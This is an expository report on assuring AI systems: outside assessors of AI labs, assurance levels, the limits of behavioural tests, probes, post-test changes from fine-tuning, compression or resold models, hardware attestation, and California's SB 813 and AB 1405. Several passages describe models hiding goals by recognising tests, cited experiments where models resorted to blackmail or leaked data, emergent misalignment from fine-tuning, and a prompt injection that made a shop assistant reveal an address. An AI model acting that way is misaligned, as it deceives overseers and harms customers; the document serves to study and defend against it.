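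METR then examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with much more access and without the threat of a veto. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

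Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI speeds up research would interest every competitor. Such secrecy isn't unusual, and a European notified body also sees technical documents that buyers don't. But a notified body works under an authority that can withdraw its authorisation, and it checks products against public requirements. METR has no such authority over it and no such requirements to apply, so a reader who can't see the evidence depends almost entirely on METR's judgment. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

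Redacted information isn't always important to an assessor's conclusions. Early in 2026, METR ran a pilot that covered AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Customers can look for a similar statement near the start of an assessor's report. Without one, they can't tell how much of the case rests on published evidence.

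### Can the assessors be independent?

Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what outsiders publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. The companies' case for some control is reasonable. Anthropic argues that some of the evidence could help malicious actors, and that outsiders with deep access can explain to the public what the evidence means without revealing it.

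Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has admitted that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR. METR also has a small staff, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has, whereas a bank supervisor's power comes from the law.

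The criticism of METR's powers is hard to answer. There is some evidence of its independence. In May it publicly criticised the evidence in Anthropic's February report, and in November it questioned the company's view of the threshold. But both times METR accepted that the risk was low. Finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable model would be a harder test of METR's independence. If Anthropic ended METR's access after such a finding, customers could at least treat that as a warning.

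Goodfire's researchers at OpenAI will study the inner workings of models mainly to help OpenAI improve them, and will publish some of what they learn. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The work may make OpenAI's models safer, but a customer should give it less weight as an independent opinion.

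The assessors generally want deeper access, and most would benefit from a larger market for assessment. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version of a model can miss dangers that arise earlier, when the developer is already using it internally. It says such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident. The argument is good, but Apollo supplies the service it calls necessary. Transluce is a nonprofit and takes no payment for its six-week pilot, though it hopes the pilot will lead to a larger programme.

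### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a scale that describes how much confidence an audit can justify. The scale would help customers tell a brief audit from an in-depth one.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor can conclude | Feasible in January 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Yes, the best existing practice |
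| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less on the company's word | Risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, and a wider view of the company | Company-wide risks, with more confidence | No |
| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to detect a company that tries to deceive | No deception serious enough to matter | No |

The evidence could include a model's internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates computing power, minutes of decisions and interviews with staff. An auditor needs more of it at higher levels because the audit covers different questions. An auditor may need only the model to find out whether it gives dangerous advice, but needs the company's records and interviews with its staff to find out whether the company ignored a warning about that advice.

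METR's access at Anthropic probably comes closest to AAL-2, since METR can compare what the company writes with much of what its staff see. Transluce's six weeks with selected tests look more like AAL-1. Neither could rule out deception by the company. A developer could hide a failed test from Transluce by not showing it, and even six people with employee-like access could miss it in a large company.

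The scale also separates depth from breadth. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that the auditing system as a whole cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on unintended behaviour during training and internal use. Even an excellent report on that subject would not show the bank whether a thief could steal its customers' data.

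Customers also need to know who checks the auditors. The proposal suggests an accreditation programme and an "auditor of auditors" that could remove a careless firm's accreditation, much as a public board oversees the auditors of American companies' accounts. California's SB 813 addresses part of this problem. Several of the proposal's contributors work for METR, Apollo, Transluce or the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would be among the first to apply for accreditation and could be among the first constrained by it.

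### Can tests show that a model has no hidden goal?

Even an honest assessor with plenty of access may be unable to check some claims. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue this about behavioural tests, in which researchers give a model tasks and watch what it does.

They claim that laws and official guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives and won't escape human control. A behavioural test records only outputs, so a model that conceals a goal whenever it recognises a test produces the same record as a model without that goal. Even a long, clean record therefore can't establish that the goal is absent.

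A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous, because one success is enough. It can also establish reasonable bounds on a model's bias or errors in a well-defined task. For example, there was no reason to expect the sepsis predictor to behave differently during a silent trial. The problem arises when a test is meant to show that a model lacks something it may be able to hide.

The value of testing depends heavily on whether models can hide their goals from it. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden goal, and that enough testing exposes all of the 100 that can't recognise the tests. The developer withdraws the exposed models.

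| Flawed models that recognise every test | Models that pass | Share of those with a hidden goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 100 | 900 | 0% |
| 20 of 100 | 920 | 2.2% |
| 50 of 100 | 950 | 5.3% |
| 100 of 100 | 1,000 | 10% |

Passing the tests lowers the risk that a model is flawed, unless every flawed model can hide its flaws from them. In the second row, the risk falls from 10% to 2.2%. But more tests of the same kind can't reduce it further, and the developer doesn't know which row applies. Seth and Sankarapu are therefore right that tests can't prove the claim, but "cannot verify" doesn't justify treating tested and untested models alike.

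Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several leading developers resorted to blackmail or leaked data when they faced conflicting goals. The models also distinguished tests from real use, which a model would need to do to hide a goal.

This can make even an improvement hard to interpret. Suppose a newer model misbehaves half as often in the same experiment, but says more often that it is being tested. It may be better behaved, better at recognising a test, or both, and the rate of misbehaviour alone can't show which. Behavioural tests are therefore better at showing that a model will misbehave than at explaining why a newer one does so less often.

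### Looking inside the model

Seth and Sankarapu want assessors to add evidence from inside the model. One method is a *linear probe*, a simple formula trained to recognise a pattern in the model's internal activity, such as one that accompanies a lie. They cite a study in which probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

Even with a probe this accurate, rare faults cause the same difficulty as they did with sepsis. If 10 of the bank's 10,000 answers are deceptive, a probe that catches 95% of them would flag nine or ten correctly and about 100 honest answers by mistake. More than nine in ten alarms would be wrong, but the probe would still be useful because staff could review 110 answers in a day or so. It could also miss a kind of deception that was absent from its training examples.

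Researchers can estimate how well such methods work by planting a hidden goal in a model and asking others to find it. Seth and Sankarapu describe one such exercise, in which teams with tools for examining models' internals did much better than a team without access to the data. Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise by accident during training, so even a perfect score would leave some doubt. Seth and Sankarapu concede that these methods are not yet mature enough to settle the question alone.

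Seth and Sankarapu's main proposal, a modest one, is that laws should limit the weight given to behavioural tests and that developers should let outside assessors use probes, alter parts of a model's internal activity to see what changes, and compare models before and after training. Some of this has begun. OpenAI is giving Apollo and METR access to *checkpoints*, saved versions of a model from different stages of training, and Goodfire will analyse models' internals. Seth and Sankarapu based their view of what outsiders can do on the usual voluntary agreements of 2024 and 2025, so the gap they describe has probably narrowed at these companies. It could widen again if the companies withdraw access.

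Seth and Sankarapu's argument is weaker on what governments ask for. They examine 21 laws, guidelines and similar documents, but many of these call for companies to document their risk management, run tests and report incidents. A company can do all of that without proving that a model has no hidden goal, and they accept that it may then have satisfied the law. A customer could mistake "complies with the law" for "has no hidden goal", just as one could mistake a SOC 2 report for a guarantee against hackers.

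### What the bank can check

The bank can't run a probe on a model it reaches only over the internet, and it has no access to the checkpoints. The table lists five claims that could matter to the bank.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who can check |
|---|---|---|
| Training did not reward the model for deceiving people | Training data, rewards and checkpoints | Developer and its assessors |
| The developer's monitors cover its own use of the model | Internal logs and staff | Developer and its assessors |
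| The model has no hidden goal | Tests, internals and training history | Developer and its assessors, but only in part |
| The agent handles this bank's complaints correctly | A sample of the bank's own complaints | Bank |
| The agent cannot pay a large refund without approval | The bank's payment system | Bank |

It would be unfair to blame a bank for not checking the first three claims. Even a very large bank with its own AI researchers lacks the evidence and couldn't get it by spending more on tests. The developer should check those claims before it sells the model, and it should give assessors enough access to find its mistakes.

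The bank can still find out in an hour or two whether anyone else has checked the model. It can ask the developer which outside assessors examined it and when, which requests for access the developer refused, and whether redactions affected the assessors' conclusions. If the bank buys the agent from a smaller supplier, that supplier should be able to pass on the answers. A large customer could also insist on a contract that requires notice of new findings, because a report on one version may not apply to the next.

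The bank also controls how much damage an undetected fault could do. Suppose the agent may pay refunds of up to $200 and handles 500 complaints a day. If it went wrong on every complaint, it could pay out $100,000 before anyone looked at the day's accounts. If the payment system caps the agent's total refunds at $5,000 a day, the bank can lose no more than that each day in refunds, whether the cause is a hidden goal, a hostile email or an ordinary mistake. The bank can test the cap with a few trial payments, without knowing how the developer trained the model.

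## When the model in use differs from the model that was tested

An assessor tests one version of a model with particular settings, but a customer may later use the model with different settings. This difference became part of a dispute about voting information in autumn 2026. In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, McQue (2026) reported for NPR that chatbots were getting voting facts wrong shortly before the US midterm elections.

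The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned the main test, which Gardner (2026) describes in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*. Researchers took common election questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions and put them to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go to vote on the wrong day or skip a required step. Claude gave a wrong or outdated answer to one voting question in three, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten.

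The overall rate is plausible. In a separate test, ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026) found that 12% of answers to general questions in English were outdated or inaccurate and another 16% were incomplete or unclear.

Anthropic disputed part of the result for Claude. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises the NPR story, the company said some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active because the researchers did part of their work through an API, the interface that lets other companies' software use a model directly. The nonprofit answered that it had checked Claude's API answers against its web answers internally and found them comparable.

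If the nonprofit is right, the missing safeguards explain few of Claude's errors. Outsiders can't easily judge an internal comparison, but publishing the paired answers would settle the matter. Safeguards also don't guarantee correct answers. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post test of six chatbots, found significant errors even though OpenAI and Anthropic had both arranged to supply their chatbots with trusted election information.

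### Who should have known which safeguards were on?

Anthropic runs the API, so it is in the best position to know which safeguards apply there. Its reply would have been more useful if it had named the missing safeguards instead of saying that some "may" have been inactive. The researchers chose to use the API, so they should have recorded which answers came through it. The problem was known by 2024, when researchers who had tested five models through APIs warned in the Las Vegas Sun that the answers don't always match those on the chatbots' websites.

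When a company builds its own voting assistant on the API, its users get only the safeguards that the API applies and the ones the company adds. Anthropic told NPR, for example, that it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude.ai to improve Claude's answers to people who ask for voting advice. Those instructions apply only on the website, so the company would have to write its own.

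The developer should publish a list of the safeguards on each of its products and interfaces so that companies building on the model can compare it with the test report. Those companies should then replace any safeguard that was in place during testing but is missing from the version they use.

### Six ways a system can change after the test

Suppose an online furniture shop builds a customer-service assistant on a well-tested model. The assistant answers questions about deliveries, looks up orders and issues small refunds. The table lists six ways the assistant could differ from the system in the developer's test report.

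| Change | At the furniture shop | Who makes it | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing filter | The API lacks a filter that the public chatbot has | Developer | Developer, and the shop if the developer documents it |
| New system prompt | The shop tells the assistant to be brief and cheerful | Shop | Shop |
| Added tools | The assistant can issue refunds | Shop | Shop |
| Customised training | The developer trains the model further on the shop's old conversations | Shop and developer | The shop sees the examples, the developer sees the new model |
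| Compression | A hosting company stores the model less precisely to save money | Host | Host |
| Silent version change | The model changes but keeps its name | Developer or host | Developer or host |

If the shop buys a finished assistant from a supplier, the supplier writes the system prompt, adds the tools and orders any extra training. The shop may not see any of the six changes unless its contract requires the supplier to report them.

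A *system prompt* is a set of instructions that the model receives with every conversation. Even a seemingly harmless instruction can cause errors. If the shop tells the assistant to be brief, the assistant may leave out the exception for sale items when it explains the returns policy. Tools make errors more serious, because a model with a refund tool can wrongly pay out money as well as misinform a customer. The developer can't test a tool it has never seen, so the shop has to test it.

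Government testing doesn't cover the differences between the tested model and the one in use. The UK AI Security Institute tests frontier models but doesn't assess their effects on specific organisations or deployments, according to the business magazine Raconteur.

Compression, which engineers call *quantisation*, stores each of the model's numbers with fewer digits. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) compared a strongly compressed version of a small Llama model with a more precise one, using 500 prompts for each test. The compressed version answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly and the more precise one 58.9%, though other differences in the set-up may explain part of that gap. On a test of toxic answers, the compressed version failed 12 times (2.4%) and the other 13 times (2.6%), so the test gives no sign that compression made the model more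 toxic. The shop would probably notice the effect of compression first in wrong answers.

Developers often change their models without announcing it. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* notes that AI companies regularly adjust models and guardrails, so its chatbot audits capture only how the chatbots respond at the time. A certificate for a hosted model has the same weakness unless the developer lets customers stay on a fixed version.

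### Customised training can weaken safety

*Fine-tuning* is further training that adjusts a finished model using examples of the behaviour a customer wants. The shop might supply 5,000 old conversations so that the assistant learns its tone and product names. The shop would probably not expect this to affect how the assistant answers a dangerous request.

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known early evidence that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. The researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary, harmless instructions, and the share of harmful requests it complied with rose from about 5% to more than 30%. The model is long obsolete, but the experiment established that a customer can cause this weakening without meaning to.

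In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples whose answers contained security flaws without mentioning them. On a selected set of open-ended questions unrelated to code, the retrained model gave "misaligned" answers, such as ones expressing hostility to people, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The version published in *Nature* in 2026 reports rates as high as 50% for some models.

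Flawed code isn't ordinary business data, so the shop shouldn't expect anything like those rates from training on its conversations. More relevant to the shop, the effect largely disappeared when the requests in the training examples explained that the flawed code was for a security class. What the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. If the shop's old conversations include staff who misled customers to avoid paying refunds, the shop should remove them before training, because the assistant might copy that trick and might also start to behave badly in other ways.

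Even training on good examples can change how a model behaves on other subjects. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) lightly trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples of computer code and found that a statistical test could usually detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia paragraphs. Such a change may be harmless, but it means the developer's test results no longer exactly describe the customised model, even on subjects the training didn't cover.

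Developers may since have added protections to their training services, and newer models could be more or less robust. The shop can find out by asking the model the same safety questions before and after training it. The developer should also run its own safety tests on the customised model.

### Testing whether a host serves the advertised model

Many hosting companies offer the same *open-weight* models, whose files anyone can download. A host can save money by compressing such a model or replacing it with a cheaper one. Gao and colleagues developed a test for such changes that a customer, such as the furniture shop, can run without the host's help.

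1. Choose 25 questions that are typical of the assistant's work.
2. Put each question ten times to a trusted copy of the original model and ten times to the hosted service, with the same settings. This gives 250 answers from each.
3. For each question, compare the answers in pairs. Count the positions at which the two answers have the same character.
4. Calculate the distance between the two sources: average matches within the original's answers + average matches within the service's answers − 2 × average matches between the two.
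5. Shuffle all the answers to each question between the two sources at random and recalculate the distance. Repeat this many times to see how large a distance chance alone produces.

Suppose two answers from the same source match in 30 positions on average. If two answers from different sources also match in 30, the distance is 30 + 30 − 60 = 0. If they match in only 24, the distance is 30 + 30 − 48 = 12. If only 4 of 1,000 random shuffles produce a distance of 12 or more, the shop can be fairly confident that the service isn't running the original model in its original form.

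A model rarely gives the same answer twice, so a single pair of different answers would not prove that the two sources differ. Asking each source the same question ten times shows the range of answers it tends to give.

In summer 2024 Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services from nine companies, which offered four Llama models between them. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven of the services differed from the models Meta had published. A service running the published model would fail the test at most about 1% of the time, so chance can't explain that many failures. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes that could affect the answers.

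Some of the differences were large. One company's version of a small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and states that Together AI learned of the research only when it became public. The code is public, so competitors can repeat the test.

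A failed test shows that the answers differ but doesn't show that they are worse. Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between the distance and a service's accuracy on programming problems. A pass isn't conclusive either, because in simulations with the same number of answers, the test typically detected a compressed or otherwise altered model 77% of the time, and it did much worse when the compression was very slight.

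The test also needs a trusted copy of the original, which a customer can't get for a closed model such as Claude or GPT. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for hosted models, notes that a customer can then only compare the service with its own earlier answers. This comparison can show that the model has changed since those answers were recorded, but not whether it was the right model at the time. It is still the only method in the survey for verifying what a host runs that a customer can use alone.

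A host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. If it sent 5%, only 12 or 13 of the shop's 250 answers would come from that model. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) argues that sufficiently rare substitutions can't be detected from the visible text alone.

### Unofficial resellers

The risk is much greater with services that resell access to well-known closed models, often more cheaply or in countries where the developer doesn't sell. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services "shadow APIs". It identified 17, which researchers had used for 187 academic papers, and tested three in depth.

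*Fingerprinting* sends a model carefully chosen questions and compares its answers with those of known models. Of 24 model offerings tested this way, 11 failed, and 3 more deviated substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers.

Measured harmfulness was sometimes lower than the official model's and sometimes nearly twice as high. Even when the score is lower, the customer is using an unknown system that the developer's test report doesn't cover. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint supports but doesn't prove a conclusion about which model is running, and that a service that passes one week could change models the next.

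The shop can avoid most of this risk without statistics by buying from the developer or from a reseller that the developer names. In the study, individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four of the services had closed by the time the researchers finished writing. A price well below the developer's own is also a warning sign.

### What secure hardware can prove

A stronger method is *attestation*, in which a computer chip signs a statement about the software it is running. The chip contains a secret key that never leaves it and a *secure enclave*, a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read or alter. The enclave calculates a *hash* of the model, a short code that would change if anyone altered the model file, and the chip signs the hash with its key.

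Schnabl and colleagues designed a way to connect this to an audit. The developer and the auditor each load encrypted files into an enclave, so that the auditor never sees the model and the developer never sees the test questions. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed record that links the hash of the model, the hash of the test and the score. When a customer asks a question, another enclave checks that the model it has loaded matches the hash in that record. It then returns the answer with a signed statement that the model with that score produced the answer.

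This would show whether a certificate covers the version in use, which is one of the hardest questions to answer about a certificate. The customer's software could check the signature on every answer automatically. This check would also catch honest mistakes, such as a host installing the wrong version. *Attestable Audit* (2026), a separate proposal with a similar name, would make it possible to verify a secret model's score on a test of resistance to hidden instructions, which the furniture shop would want to know.

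Schnabl and colleagues report that the early version cost 21.7 times as much as running the model on an ordinary graphics processor (GPU), the usual chip for AI. Their price table suggests that the true figure was about 48 times, since it lists 100,000 tokens (pieces of words) at $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU. The figure of 21.7 seems to be for an ordinary processor without an enclave. The enclave was also slow, at 1.84 tokens a second, so a 200-token answer would take nearly two minutes. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in enclaves could bring the extra cost down to about five times.

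*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, AFTUNE, that reduces the computation needed for verification by checking only samples. It covers both customised training and everyday use. The host trains the model on its normal machines but divides the work into blocks and sends the customer a hash of the results at the edges of each block. The customer then chooses some blocks at random, and an enclave repeats their calculations and compares the results. The host must commit to its hashes before it knows which blocks the customer will choose.

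The chance of catching a dishonest host depends on how many blocks it tampers with. If a host tampers with 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, the chance is about 65%. If it tampers with only one block, the chance is 1%. Replacing the whole model would be much easier to catch, because it affects every block.

AFTUNE slowed training by 11% to 36% for two language models. It also required the host to store 131 to 304 gigabytes of records for every 2,048 training examples, which could become a serious expense. For everyday answers, the check was reliable only with higher-precision arithmetic. With a common lower-precision format, normal rounding differences were large enough for an attacker to hide changes among them.

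### What attestation can't show

Attestation proves which model ran, but not that the test was any good. The furniture shop can't learn from a signed toxicity score whether the assistant knows the returns policy. If the tested model has a hidden goal, attestation will only confirm that the customer is using that same model.

Hardware attestation also requires trusting the chip maker. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) says this shifts the need for trust rather than removing it. For most organizations, trusting a large chip maker is still better than trusting an unknown host. A purely mathematical method would avoid relying on the chip maker, but Jin and colleagues cite one that takes up to 15 minutes to generate a proof for a single token from a medium-sized model.

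The signature covers only what the enclave measured. If it measured the model but not the system prompt, filters and tools, the shop could be running the tested model with the wrong instructions. Some newer proposals cover these parts. *FlashProve-Next* would include hidden prompts. *KNOX* (2026) covers each model in a multi-model agent, so that nobody can swap one unnoticed. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) would give the user signed proof that a named safeguard ran on a particular answer. That proof would have answered the question about Claude's voting safeguards, although a safeguard can run and still miss an error.

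Customers can't buy most of this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that Google and Amazon offer secure enclaves to customers who run their own software, but not as part of their AI model services. It adds that OpenAI and Anthropic don't document such a service, although Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* discusses how one could work. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could comply within two or three years if a regulator required it.

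Buyers should also check which machine an attestation describes. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) presents a secured gateway that passes messages between a customer and a model's developer. But the model runs on the developer's machines, so the customer still has to trust the developer about which model answered.

### What EU rules require the model's developer to pass on

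The EU's AI Act has separate rules for *general-purpose* models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. Since August 2025, Article 53 has required developers of these models to give companies that build AI systems on them enough information to understand what the model can and can't do and to meet their own legal duties. This information must include the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, release date, the formats and length of text it accepts, the technical requirements for building it into a system, and the type and origin of its training data.

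The required list doesn't include safety test results or the filters on each interface. A company could argue that it needs this information to understand the model's limitations, but the developer could reply that a general description is enough. The developer must keep the listed information up to date, though the Act doesn't require advance notice of each change. The duty to provide this information doesn't cover free and open-source models, unless they are powerful enough to count as a systemic risk under the Act.

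The furniture shop is entitled to the information if it builds its own assistant. If it buys a finished one, the supplier has that right instead, and the shop has to ask the supplier for the information.

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the developer of a new one. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2025, this normally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the company doesn't know how much computing power the original took and can't estimate it, it can use a threshold of a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is classed as posing a systemic risk. The new developer's duties cover only the modification, such as documenting the new training data.

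The shop will come nowhere near this. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is 6 × the number of values in the model × the number of tokens. If the shop trains a model with 70 billion values on 10,000 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, that makes

6 × 70 billion × 20 million = 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations,

or about one four-thousandth of the lower threshold.

A high threshold makes sense for paperwork, because shops shouldn't all have to document a frontier model. But computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. Training GPT-4o on the 6,000 code examples that changed its behaviour also used far less computing power than the threshold. So these rules may not require either the shop or the original developer to test the customised model, but the shop should test it anyway. Other rules can apply if the assistant does something high-risk.

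### A regression test for the furniture shop

A *regression test* repeats the same set of cases after every change to check whether anything has got worse. The furniture shop can build one in a few days.

1. Write down the current set-up: the model's version, the host, the system prompt, the tools and the filters.
2. Collect 200 cases, mostly from real conversations with the customers' details removed. Include requests that the assistant should refuse or pass to a member of staff.
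3. Decide in advance which results would stop the change.
4. Run the cases on the old and new set-ups, with refunds going to a test account.
5. Compare the results case by case, and keep the old set-up available in case the new one fails.

The shop should do this before it edits the system prompt, adds a tool, retrains the model, or moves to a new version or host. A staff member who needs half a minute to judge each answer can judge 200 in less than two hours.

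To detect silent changes to the model, the shop can save ten answers to each of 25 fixed questions on the day it approves the assistant. Each week it collects a new set of answers and uses the test that Gao and colleagues developed to compare them with the saved ones. It should ask the model directly, without the order database, because otherwise the answers would change with the orders. If each test has a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year of weekly tests is about 41%. After a first alarm, the shop should therefore repeat the test and then run the full 200 cases, rather than switch the assistant off.

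Suppose the developer announces that it will retire the shop's version of the model in two months. The shop tries the replacement and gets these results.

| Cases | Number | Old model passes | New model passes | The shop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about deliveries and returns | 100 | 96 | 90 | Investigate if clearly more answers get worse than better |
| Requests that need a member of staff | 40 | 38 | 39 | Investigate if the result falls by more than two |
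| Messages with hidden instructions | 30 | 30 | 29 | Any new failure stops the change |
| Refunds above the limit | 30 | 30 | 30 | Any failure stops the change |

The total drops only slightly, from 194 passes to 188, but the new model isn't ready. Among the questions about deliveries and returns, eight answers got worse and two got better. If the two models were equally good, a split at least this lopsided against the new one would happen about 5% of the time. That is unlikely enough to justify reading the eight answers. Six of them leave out the exception for sale items, because the new model follows the instruction to be brief more strictly than the old one. The shop can fix this by adding the exception to the system prompt.

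The hidden instruction is more serious because it made the assistant reveal another customer's delivery address. The shop removes the assistant's access to addresses, which it doesn't need for most questions, and reports the failure to the developer.

Even after thirty correct refusals, the true failure rate could still be almost 10%, so the shop also sets the limit in its payment system, as the bank does for its refund agent. It then reruns all 200 cases, because the new sentence in the system prompt and the missing addresses are also changes.

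## California's independent verifiers: should a certificate protect those who rely on it?

The furniture shop has a good reason to rerun its tests after every change, because it is liable for the assistant's mistakes. Legislators in several American states have considered reducing or removing that liability for companies whose AI systems an approved outside body has verified. California debated such a bill, SB 813, for a year and a half. By the time Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026, it no longer offered this protection.

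### How the protection disappeared

CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) reproduces every version of the bill. It began in February 2025 as a proposal about how long occupational therapists must keep their records. In March, its author, Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the whole text with a plan for private bodies to certify AI systems. The organisation Fathom sponsored the plan and hoped to become one of those bodies.

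| Version | Who approves the certifiers | Effect of a certificate or audit in an injury lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Attorney general | Complete defence for developers and deployers, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Attorney general | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
| January 2026 | New state commission | None stated |
| July 2026 | State agency, using a new commission's criteria | An audit is relevant evidence |
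| September 2026 (enacted) | Government Operations Agency | An audit is relevant evidence |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for an April 2025 hearing, objects that the bill's March version gave near total immunity to everyone involved, including careless deployers. McNerney agreed to a presumption for developers only. By January 2026 the presumption was also gone, and the bill's summary in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) doesn't mention one.

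The sentence about evidence was among the changes McNerney accepted in July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Legislators then dropped the commission and the state safety standards it would have written. The Senate approved the final version 37–0, according to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

### What the enacted law does

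The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Government Operations Agency then has a year to decide how an auditor can qualify as an *independent verification organization* (IVO). Applicants must show that they are competent and describe their methods, and the agency must consider whether they are independent of the companies they assess. A company may pay its verifier at market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. This rules out the most direct conflict of interest, though a verifier may still want to please a client that could hire a different one next year.

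The state approves verifiers, not AI products. Earlier versions of the law required verifiers to certify AI systems and to withdraw the certificate from any system that no longer met their requirements, but the enacted law contains neither duty. It defines a "covered AI audit" as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. Such an audit is closer to a SOC 2 report than to a test of the product. A previous definition covered assessments of whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. A deployer should therefore find out what the verifier examined before concluding anything about the product.

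A single sentence sets the legal effect of an audit. If someone sues over harm from the "development, modification, or use" of an AI system, the fact that an audit took place is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A court can therefore consider the audit and still find the developer or deployer careless.

The sentence refers to an audit that someone has performed but doesn't say whether the company must have passed it, so a sensible court would also ask for the result. The audit must also follow "a standard identified under this chapter", but the agency no longer has to write any safety standards, and the law doesn't explain which existing ones will count. Verification is therefore unlikely to have this effect before 2028.

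Even then, the change may be small. The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, argued in 2025 that courts could already consider whether a company had followed meaningful industry standards.

SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and a company isn't liable under it just because it failed to meet a standard. The agency must state on its website that it doesn't endorse any AI system.

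### The auditor registry

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, on the same day. It requires the agency to open a public registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit. They must follow rules on independence.

- An auditor must turn down a company if a financial, business or employment tie could reasonably be expected to impair its judgment. A reasonable fee doesn't count as such a tie.
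- It must not audit its own work, such as a control it designed for the company.
- Its staff must not seek a job with the company during the audit, or audit work they were responsible for there in the previous 12 months.
- It must keep the evidence behind its results for at least ten years.

Registration under AB 1405 is weaker evidence of an auditor's competence than designation as an IVO. The agency publishes the standards the auditor says it uses and the certifications it says it holds, but AB 1405 doesn't expressly require the agency to check the auditor's competence before registration. People can report misconduct afterwards, and the agency can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

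The rules on audit reports will probably help deployers more. A report must give the scope of the audit, its results and the basis for them, and any deficiencies the auditor found. It must also describe the audit's limitations, including matters within its scope that the auditor didn't assess and any material gaps in the auditor's access. A hospital would learn, for example, if the auditor of a sepsis predictor had never seen the test data. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own professional standards, so their reports may differ.

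AB 1405 doesn't require the auditor to give the report to anyone except the company it audited. It gives that company's customers no right to a copy, so a deployer should ask for one before signing a contract.

Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because they would create a separate California system while national and international standards were still developing. A separate system could raise costs for companies that sell in many states, although SB 813 requires the agency to align its criteria with existing standards where practicable and to accept equivalent audits.

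### One injury under different rules

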